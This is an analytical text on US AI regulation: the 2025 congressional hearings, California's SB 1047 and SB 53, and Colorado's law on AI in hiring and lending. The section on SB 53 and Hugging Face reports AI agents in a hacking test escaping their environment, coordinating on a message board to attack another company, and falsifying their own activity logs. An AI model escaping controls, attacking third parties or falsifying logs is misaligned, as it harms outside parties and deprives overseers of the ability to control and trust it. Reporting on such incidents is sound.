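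All four witnesses were technology executives, and according to PBS they all asked lawmakers to streamline policy. One was Altman, who in 2023 had proposed a federal agency to license powerful models (see "Licensing: who may build and release a model"). Fortune (2025) called his new testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance. He now said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025), and he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

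What counted as a burden had also changed. In his opening statement, Cruz attacked government guidance documents and best practices as "a wolf in sheep's clothing". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, then asked each executive whether the country needed standards from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three said yes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). On this point, Cruz was asking for less government than most of the companies testifying.

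Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, also asked Altman about OpenAI's restructuring and whether the company would honour its charter, according to her office's *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (2025). *Winning the AI Race* (2025), a summary by the government-relations firm Tiber Creek Group, lists privacy, deepfakes, copyright and jobs among the topics.

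In 2025, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on 21 May titled "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership". A House Judiciary subcommittee held one on 18 September, and its official record is the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), subtitled "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" The table sorts examples of questions from the 19 members who took a turn in May and the 12 who spoke before the chairman's closing questions in September.

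| Subject | Energy and Commerce, 21 May | Judiciary, 18 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost and patchwork | What would European-style rules do to a two-person start-up? (Guthrie, R) How do differing state laws affect innovation? (Kean, R) | What does a patchwork do to new entrants? (Gooden, R) How could one model satisfy 17 states? (Lieu, D) |
| China | Is the United States still ahead? (Fulcher, R) | No question |
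| Harm to particular people | Which dangers to consumers most need rules? (Schakowsky, D) How can Congress protect children? (Soto, D) | What is the risk to children if government does nothing? (Swalwell, D) |
| Loss of control | No question | No question, but one speech (Kiley, R) |
| Enforcement | Does Europe single out American firms for fines? (Bilirakis, R) How can disclosure be more than box-checking? (Mullin, D) | Would a ban on state AI laws impede parents' lawsuits? (Johnson, D) Should creators be able to sue over tampering? (Cline, R) |

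Some questions fit none of these rows, such as those on how copyright law should treat training data. In May, the questions divided more clearly by party than by subject. Eight of the eleven Republicans asked about the burden of European rules or about differing state laws, and none of the eight Democrats did. Seven Democrats directed all their questions to one witness, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Only one Republican asked her anything. Members of each party mostly asked their own side's witness to repeat an argument, which the other party then did not address.

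Cliff Bentz of Oregon, the Republican who did question Kak, said that investors were putting enormous sums into AI and that the need to recover the money pushed companies towards business models that take advantage of consumers. He asked all four witnesses whether there was a better way to fund AI. Marc Bhargava, an investor at General Catalyst, defended the returns from automation. Adam Thierer, the defender of permissionless innovation, talked about Europe's mistakes, and Kak talked about cuts to medical research. Only Heather answered directly, saying he knew of no better model. The hearing did not return to the link between funding and harm. Thierer's answer is a small but clear example of the innovation argument displacing another question.

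Debate over who may regulate AI took time from debate over what to require. A week before the May hearing, the full committee had approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws (see "The federal fight over state AI laws"). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the ban, remarked that the hearing had "kind of turned into a debate about the proposed moratorium". Democrats did as much as Republicans to turn it into one. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, complained with some justification that the discussion should have come before the vote. Because the vote came first, the testimony on 21 May could not have influenced it.

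The change since 2023 has other obvious explanations besides the innovation argument. A different party chaired the hearings, and some were held by different committees, including two that deal with commerce. A new president had promised to remove barriers to AI. The innovation argument gave Republicans a reason for the new agenda, but they might have set much the same one without it.

### Thierer's case for a lighter approach

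Thierer, by then at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified at both House hearings. He is most persuasive on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. A company trains such a model once and offers it everywhere. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who testified with him in September, said that training a second version to suit one state would be a billion-dollar undertaking. A training rule passed in California therefore affects people in Ohio, who have no vote there. Other states could not avoid the effects of such a rule, which weakens the argument by defenders of state law that states are laboratories whose experiments others can copy or avoid.

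The *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025) argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence relevant to the safety of frontier models. Thierer wanted Congress to preempt state rules on these models, which would bar states from making or enforcing their own. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee frontier safety, with more money and authority if Congress chose to provide them. He also wanted to block states from requiring bias audits before release. States could still punish harmful uses under their consumer-protection and anti-discrimination laws, and set policy for AI in policing, schools and elections. He was open to new federal transparency rules and narrow liability rules.

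He supported the small-firm argument by pointing out that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, over 130 of them in New York, and that they defined basic terms such as "high risk" and even "artificial intelligence" differently. A start-up without a lawyer can't follow them all. The count overstates the problem, though, because a bill costs a company nothing until it passes. Kak told the May hearing that about half of the state proposals concerned deepfakes, which would barely affect a firm selling accounting software.

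As precedents, Thierer cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing certain taxes on the internet, and federal laws that limit state rules on airlines, railways and medical devices. The 1998 act protected online commerce from taxes, so it is a weak precedent for suspending safety rules. In September he told the chairman, Darrell Issa, that nobody would want 50 versions of the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Aviation Administration. That is true, but both agencies require approval before a new drug or aircraft goes into use. The comparison therefore supports a single national regulator with the power to refuse approval, which the House Energy and Commerce chairman, Brett Guthrie, had told the May hearing he feared.

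Thierer also told both committees that opinion was turning, and he cited Democrats as evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had vetoed a major AI bill in 2024 after members of Congress from his own party urged him to. Governors Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York had publicly worried about each state setting its own rules. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado had signed his state's AI law and a year later endorsed the federal moratorium, which Thierer called "buyer's remorse". Polis had stated the same doubts when he signed the law, however, so his endorsement is weaker evidence of a change. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, gave opposite evidence in September, saying that 17 Republican governors and 20 Republican attorneys general had opposed the moratorium, which the Senate had by then rejected 99 to 1. Some politicians in each party had moved away from its usual position,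 so neither list proves that opinion in general had changed.

Thierer's position had also moved a little. He defended the moratorium in May, but by September he was offering it as one option alongside a narrower law that would preempt particular kinds of state rules. Issa agreed with a Democratic colleague that preempting state rules without replacing them "would not be well received".

### The replies from Kak and Richards

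Kak's main reply was that action on some harms cannot wait for the courts. She began with Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot made by Character.AI. She also described older, more ordinary systems that officials use on people who never chose them. One had cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas, and another had falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. She argued that if existing law were enough, companies would not be releasing so many products that exploit children. This only partly answers the claim that general laws already cover AI, because an adequate law can still fail if nobody enforces it. Heather made this point about the New Orleans police, who secretly used facial recognition even though a city ordinance already restricted it.

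She also argued that concern for small firms is a reason to regulate AI. Most small businesses buy AI rather than build it, so they need protection from sellers who exaggerate, and they need developers to tell them what is in the product. When something goes wrong, she said, large developers pass responsibility down to smaller firms that lack the information to find the fault.

In September the opposing witness was Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis. He said that if Congress had barred states from regulating the internet in 2000, Americans would lack, among other things, laws that make companies tell customers about data breaches. He argued that without state privacy and security laws, people would still be afraid to give Amazon their credit card numbers. He may be right that trust helped online trade grow, but he offered no measurement. Thierer attributed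 the same growth to the absence of rules, and both men were inferring a cause from a single case.

Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Richards whether Congress had ever eliminated state laws without replacing them with a national law. Richards said, "I can't think of one." Thierer's written statement contains at least a partial answer, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services while the federal government was also withdrawing from regulating them. But the act left air safety under federal control, and the comparison with AI is harder to make on safety.

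A less noticed disagreement concerned lawsuits. Thierer's argument depends on courts being able to deal with harm after it happens. Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, warned that a broad ban on state AI laws could take that remedy away. He pointed out that the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that when a federal statute refers to a state's "requirements", the word includes duties under the common law, the judge-made law behind most injury claims. Issa and Frazier thought that Congress could easily protect such claims with careful drafting. But Thierer's written statement cites as a precedent the preemption clause of the medical-device law, the statute at issue in *Riegel*, and copying that clause could block the lawsuits his argument depends on.

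Lieu got the most useful answers by pressing both sides. He asked Thierer which areas Congress should regulate, since it clearly would not preempt state law without putting something in its place. Thierer proposed building on NIST's work and on ideas that states such as California had already developed. Lieu then asked Richards how a company could comply if each of 17 states demanded different tests of the same model. Richards conceded that it "would be very challenging" and said he would welcome a reasonable federal law that displaced state ones. By the end, Thierer and Richards both accepted some federal rules and some preemption. They still disagreed about whether states should have to stop regulating before Congress had acted, a narrower dispute than the hearing's title suggested.

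### How members used China

China came up throughout the 2025 hearings, mostly as a premise, but in May Russ Fulcher of Idaho asked whether the United States was still ahead. Bhargava said yes, but estimated that many Chinese models were 85% to 90% of the way to the best American ones. He also said that models change every three to six months, so falling behind by even a few months matters. In its strongest form, the argument is that if the lead is short and the technology moves that fast, a rule that delays each release by half a year could use up the lead.

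The witnesses did not give the length of the delay. Bhargava came closest when he said that European companies in his firm's portfolio had sent auditors material on three models and had waited over a year without really hearing back. He didn't name the companies or say whether they had to keep the models off the market while they waited. The state measures that Kak described, such as telling people that an AI system helped make a decision about their job, would not delay the training of a model.

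Speakers contradicted one another about China's rules. At the 2024 hearing on election deepfakes, Gupta cited China as a country that regulates too heavily. In May 2025 Guthrie worried about an agency that would have to approve algorithms while "China's just turning them out". At the same hearing Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, described China's 2023 regulations on generative AI. The rules exempt organisations that research or develop the technology without offering it to the public, and she asked whether American developers could count on similar certainty. Her example supports leaving research unregulated. It also shows that a country can regulate public chatbots and remain close behind the United States, as speakers at these hearings usually described China.

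The chairmen also cited Europe as a warning, but their figures supported less than they claimed. Guthrie said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 2008, that the American one was now about 75% bigger, and that Europe's privacy law was "a big part of it". That law took effect in 2018, ten years into the period. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the choice between innovation and regulation false, much as Anu Bradford does, and asked Bhargava about immigration, research funding and bankruptcy law instead. Bhargava agreed that many things had held Europe back, including its 24 official languages, and maintained that too much regulation was one of them.

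Democrats rarely challenged the idea of an AI race. Cantwell said she was "all for winning", and Kak asked for "a race to the top". Raskin came closer to objecting when he said it would be dangerous to assume that America must become more like China to compete with it. Once both sides accept that the purpose of AI policy is to win, supporters of a safety rule must also show that it helps the country win. Several Democrats made that case by arguing that rules build the public trust on which adoption depends.

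### Extinction, present harms and "safety"

The AI Now Institute has argued instead that present harms were neglected because talk of human extinction crowded them out. Parts of the 2023 record fit this explanation. Altman spoke of his fear that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But the same subcommittee gave whole hearings to journalism and to election deepfakes. Leach, who shares AI Now's concern for present harms, blames the promised benefits of AI for pushing them aside. Talk of extinction and talk of benefits could both have had this effect, but nobody has measured how the time was divided.

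The explanation does not hold for 2025. No member asked about loss of control on 21 May. In September, 12 members spoke before the chairman's closing questions, and only Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, raised it. He made a speech and asked no questions. Present harms came up throughout both House hearings, and parents whose children had died attended the September one. Children's safety competed for time with the patchwork of state laws, European regulation and the moratorium, but hardly at all with extinction.

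Kiley's complaint was the reverse of AI Now's. He thought Congress focused on familiar aspects of AI, such as energy and water, and neglected the larger changes ahead. He mentioned that AI systems might start improving themselves, and he wanted federal money for research on alignment, the effort to make such systems act as people intend. He also saw merit in incident reporting and in disclosure of companies' safety protocols. But he also used the size of the danger to argue against state experiments, saying that "we only get one shot". Frazier had made a similar argument about biological weapons. He said that AI makes them easier to build and that a defence relying on second-rate AI would fail, so no state law should hold up the training of frontier models. People who fear catastrophe can thus argue for either more oversight or less, depending on whether they think the greater danger comes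 from building the system or from not having it.

Yew and Judge make a related charge in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), that companies use the practices and vocabulary of "AI safety" against oversight, for instance by steering regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Some of the testimony fits that description. When Gus Bilirakis, who chaired the May hearing, asked what investors were doing about risk, Bhargava described four checks that his firm makes before investing in an AI company, including a test of the model's outputs and a written account from the founder of what might go wrong. He later told Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, that it was "great" that documentation tools known as model cards had come from industry. But when Lee asked whether these disclosures should be voluntary, Bhargava said that the government should require them, "as long as it's minimalistic",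 which counts against reading such practices only as a way of avoiding the law.

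## California's frontier model bills: SB 1047 and SB 53

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which is close to the mandatory but minimal disclosure that Bhargava had accepted before the House that May. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The main duty in SB 1047 was to take care to prevent a catastrophe, whereas SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish a plan for preventing one and follow it.

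### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned (trained further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

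The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

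Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether staff were following it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything besides training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer made this judgement itself, without the official approval that licensing would require, and could later have to defend it in court.

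A "full shutdown" meant stopping training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Developers would have had to state in the protocol when they would do this, and to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

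The largest fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. They applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In other cases, the attorney general could ask a court to order the developer to comply.

### What the amendments removed

The first version of SB 1047 relied on a "positive safety determination". This was a developer's reasonable belief that a model neither had a "hazardous capability" nor came close to having one, according to the law firm Foley's summary, *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Legislators dropped that test and made many other changes before the last revision, which LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates to 22 August 2024.

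| Change during 2024 | Objection it answered | What the bill lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No more positive safety determination | Nobody can know what an untrained model will be able to do | A finding of safety before training |
| A $100 million cost floor, in place of a clause on models with similar performance | Start-ups and universities would fall under the bill as computing got cheaper | Cheaper models with the same abilities |
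| Shutdown only of copies that the developer controls | A developer cannot switch off a model that others have downloaded | Any way to stop those copies |
| A company that spends over $10 million on fine-tuning becomes the responsible developer | The original developer would answer for other people's changes | Part of the original developer's responsibility |
| No Frontier Model Division | A new regulator was premature | A state office devoted to supervising developers |
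| "Reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance", and no perjury penalty | The standard was unclear, and an honest mistake could lead to prosecution | A stricter standard and a criminal sanction |
| Fines only after harm or an imminent threat | The state would punish companies for risks that might never materialise | Fines for careless practice alone |

Most of these changes made the bill easier to follow. Courts have long experience with "reasonable care", the usual standard in injury cases. But the last change took away much of the bill's force before an accident, when a safety rule is most useful.

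The redrafting also left at least one gap. The final text made developers responsible for "derivatives" of their models, but read literally, its definition of a fine-tuned derivative covers only fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million. It leaves out a copy whose safeguards someone has removed for a few thousand dollars. This was probably a drafting mistake, and the developer's own tests still had to consider such changes, but it supports the complaint that the duties were hard to interpret.

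### The companies' letters and the letter from Congress

In a July 2024 letter, the AI company Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener made changes. It opposed a new state regulator and fines before any harm had occurred, and it argued that the science of testing models was too young for officials to prescribe methods. The August amendments adopted much of what it wanted. In a second letter, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still found some aspects "concerning or ambiguous to us", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

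OpenAI made the innovation argument in its letter that August, warning that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. It called for federal rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. Wiener replied that leaving would not help, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. He also argued that the cost thresholds exempted most start-ups and that Congress had historically been slow to regulate technology. Wiener could address much of Anthropic's criticism by changing particular clauses, but he could not resolve OpenAI's objection that way because OpenAI wanted Congress to act instead of the state.

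Eight California members of Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, also wrote to Newsom. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical" and complained that the bill neglected harms already occurring, such as misinformation and discrimination. The AI Now Institute complained that talk of extinction crowded out present harms, but the members of Congress cited present harms as a reason to reject a law about catastrophe.

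The members also worried about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. This objection concerned both design and innovation. The limit on the shutdown duty solved the design problem, since developers no longer had to control copies they could not reach. They still had to take reasonable care over how others might modify a model, which could have discouraged some from releasing one openly and so hurt start-ups and researchers who build on free models. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so there is more reason to test it carefully first.

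### Newsom's reasons for the veto

SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and he thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

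Newsom put less emphasis on innovation in his veto message than OpenAI had in its letter. He opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He warned that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", and closed by saying he hoped not to thwart the technology's promise unnecessarily. He did not say which of the bill's duties would slow a company down, or by how much.

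Newsom gave more space to the objection that the bill covered too little. It applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and he feared this would give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He wanted the law to consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

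Governor Newsom also objected that SB 1047 would hold a large model to strict standards "even [for] the most basic functions", presumably tasks such as summarising emails. The bill addressed dangers that come from what a model can do, whereas his objection makes sense for dangers that come from the task a customer gives it. A model able to help design a biological weapon keeps that ability even if its developer sells it as an email assistant.

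In a statement, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill in his veto message both for not going far enough and for going too far. The amendments had also helped make the bill narrow, which Newsom criticised. Legislators had added the cost floor to reassure start-ups and universities, and it excluded the cheaper models that Newsom now said might be dangerous.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same gap. It applies only to models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and it reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The obvious difference is that SB 53 requires less of those companies. This suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to the veto than Newsom admitted in his message. He could reply that a narrow disclosure law is less likely to give a false sense of security because it promises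 less, or that his expert advisers had changed his mind.

### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom asked a group of researchers to propose guardrails for a future law. Its leader, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had argued that SB 1047 would harm American innovation, and her own AI start-up had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), nevertheless set out principles for regulating AI on the basis of "trust but verify". Companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and others would check what they disclosed.

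Wiener then expanded SB 53 to follow the report, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The table compares the questions a developer must answer under the two bills.

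| Question for the developer | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How will you prevent a catastrophe? | Write and follow a protocol, and take reasonable care | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Could this model cause one? | Assess it before release and keep repeatable test records | Publish a summary of your assessments by the time of release |
| May you release it? | Not if an unreasonable risk remains | No such limit |
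| Can you shut it down? | You must be able to | No such duty |
| Who checks your work? | An independent auditor, every year | Describe how you use outside assessors, if you do |
| What has gone wrong? | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| What if you break the law? | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, even without harm |

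SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because the state can fine a company for a missing or false document even if no one has been hurt. But a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that promises more in its framework has more promises it could break, so it has some reason to promise little. But customers, journalists and rivals can compare the published frameworks, which gives it a reason to promise more. The blogger thezvi had summed up the safeguards in SB 1047 as mostly a requirement to have a policy, publish it and follow it, a description that fits SB 53 better.

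Whistleblower protections also became narrower. SB 1047 covered employees in general, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports a legal violation. But if the engineer reports a monitoring failure that is dangerous but breaks no law, they may lack protection.

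Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to industry lobbying. The public record also fits the explanation that Governor Newsom, who had already vetoed SB 1047, would sign only what his own experts had recommended. Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). That group, which campaigns for AI safeguards, objected mainly that the law gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments.

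### SB 53 and the attack on Hugging Face

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came in February 2026. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied the allegation (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026).

A much more serious case followed in July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. AI agents running on the models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, according to KQED.

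In the state's view, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or the results of a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

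The fourth definition may fit the attack. The evaluation group METR reported in late August, after the hearing, that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had set up the test to measure the models' hacking, not whether they would deceive their developer, so the exception for tests may not apply. It is debatable whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even if Snow's reading is correct, a state official could conclude that a law on frontier safety did not require a report when hundreds of agents broke into another company.

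Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's text supports him on reporting, since its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of controls, provided that the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack. Its ban on risky releases did not apply to models a company was still testing, and the first annual audit might not have taken place by July. The best argument that it could have prevented the attack is that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity had met the bill's definition, the duty to report within 72 hours might have alerted the state then.

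Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another member of Congress who signed the 2024 letter, said they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna still preferred federal regulation and called for an institute to regulate the training method he blamed for the attack.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI backed four more state bills in September, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for auditors. (Another proposal, SB 813, appears in "Liability: who pays for harm".) A large company can gain from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford, which is one route to regulatory capture. SB 53 limits that advantage because its main duties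 apply only to companies above a revenue threshold.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. This partly supports the claim that existing law is enough, since the state could sue without a special AI statute. But the complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. A broader reporting duty could have given the state some of that information before it had to issue subpoenas.

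Outsiders cannot yet judge whether companies comply with the rest of SB 53. Incident reports and companies' summaries of the risks from using their models internally are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised totals until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

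### Has anyone left California?

OpenAI predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave because of SB 1047, but the bill never took effect, so nobody can test the prediction. SB 53 has not led to any documented exodus or measured slowdown. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year since SB 53 passed. It calls the law a critical first step and recommends that California gather more information on serious incidents and improve its capacity to assess models. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports, so they know the field well but are not all independent of it.

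The lack of visible damage is evidence against the broadest form of the innovation argument, that any state rule on frontier models will drive companies away. It is only weak evidence about the effects of the stricter duties in SB 1047. SB 53 applies to a handful of very large companies, and according to the legislature, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that mostly required what they already did was unlikely to slow them much.

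Company departures from California would be a poor measure of SB 53's effect, because the law's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where a company has its headquarters. Moving the head office to another state would not by itself remove the duties. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

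## Colorado's law on AI in hiring, lending and housing

While California's bills dealt with disasters that a few of the largest AI models might cause, Colorado's legislators started with software that helps companies decide whom to hire, lend to or accept as a tenant. In May 2024 they passed the first broad American law on such decisions, but it never took effect. They postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, which covers decisions from 1 January 2027.

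### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered any AI system that made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected whether someone got education, work, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help, or what they paid for it. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could change the result, so an AI system's score for an applicant counted even when a manager made the final choice.

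The law was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", in which the use of an AI system leads to unlawful differential treatment or impact because of characteristics such as age, race, sex or disability. Legislators required companies to look for discrimination that was already illegal, without waiting for a complaint, rather than banning a new kind.

Both the developer of a system and the "deployer" that uses it, such as an employer or a bank, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. They also had more specific duties.

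| Who owed the duty | To whom | What they owed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Deployer | Documents on training data, known limits, tests for discrimination and proper use |
| Developer | Attorney general and known deployers | A warning within 90 days of learning that the system had probably discriminated |
| Deployer | Attorney general | A notice within 90 days of discovering discrimination, and impact assessments on request |
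| Deployer | The public | A website statement on its systems and how it managed their risks |
| Deployer | The person concerned | Notice before the decision; reasons, correction of data and an appeal after a bad one |

An impact assessment was the deployer's written account of a system's purpose, the data it used, its performance and whether it created a risk of discrimination. The deployer had to complete one at least once a year and after any substantial modification. The law did not specify a test, so it did not clearly require an employer to compare how often the software rejected people of different races or ages. The attorney general could demand to see an assessment, but the public could not get one under the state's open-records law.

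A deployer that had fewer than 50 employees and did not train the system on its own data could usually skip the assessment, the website statement and a required risk-management programme. It still had to give applicants notice, reasons and an appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

### One rejected applicant under both laws

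Suppose a woman in Denver applies to be a warehouse supervisor at a company with 400 employees. The company uses software that scores applications. A data vendor's record wrongly shows that she left her last job after two months. The software gives her a low score, and a manager rejects her without reading her application.

Under the 2024 law, the employer would have had to tell her about the software before the decision. After rejecting her, it would have had to give her the principal reasons, explain how the software had contributed, and identify the type and source of the data. She would probably have spotted the error, and could then have corrected the record and appealed to the employer. A person would have reviewed the decision if technically feasible. The employer would also have had to keep an assessment of whether the software might discriminate. If it had ignored these duties, she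 could have complained to the attorney general, but she could not have sued under this law.

The law that replaced it, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires the employer to tell her less at first. The employer can give advance notice by posting a prominent link near the application form. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, but it no longer has to state the principal reasons. She has to ask for the name of the software, its developer, and the categories and sources of the data about her.

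If she finds the error, she can correct the dates of her last job. She has no right to correct the score, because the law excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". She can also request human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the 2024 law, the employer could refuse a review if it was technically impossible or against her own interest. Now the employer can also argue that a review would cost too much. But the new law is stricter about what counts as a review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and consider the relevant evidence, and can't simply default to the software's output.

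She still can't sue under the law itself. If she sues under existing discrimination law, the court must divide fault between the employer and the developer, and a contract that makes one of them pay for the other's discrimination is generally void. These rules address Amba Kak's 2025 complaint to the House that large developers pass responsibility down to the smaller firms that buy from them.

### Does existing discrimination law already cover this?

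In a letter to Governor Jared Polis, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), the American Financial Services Association and fifteen other organisations complained that legislators had rushed the bill through in less than four weeks, and that it would deter investment and hurt start-ups. Colorado would also be acting alone, because Connecticut's similar bill had failed. The Colorado Technology Association called many of the requirements "vague and very broad", as The Colorado Sun (2024) reported, and objected that the definition of AI could describe all software. The objection about the definition was partly unfair, since most of the duties applied only to systems involved in consequential decisions.

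The best argument against the 2024 law was that employment and anti-discrimination laws already protect people, whatever technology a company uses. Rejecting older applicants because of their age, for example, is illegal whether a chatbot or a person does it. The 2024 law's definition of discrimination supports this argument, because it covers only what other laws already prohibit.

The reply is that applicants cannot sue if they cannot see how a decision was made. Material on the New Mexico Legislature's website quotes a supporter of Colorado's law as saying that consumers were "totally in the dark" about software that might screen them out of a job. But even an applicant who knows about the software may have no way to tell that it discriminates. For example, it might recommend 300 of 1,000 younger applicants for interview and 150 of 1,000 equally qualified older ones. Each of the 850 rejected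 older applicants would get a refusal that didn't reveal the pattern. A court could order the employer to hand over the figures, but a lawyer needs some reason to bring the case first.

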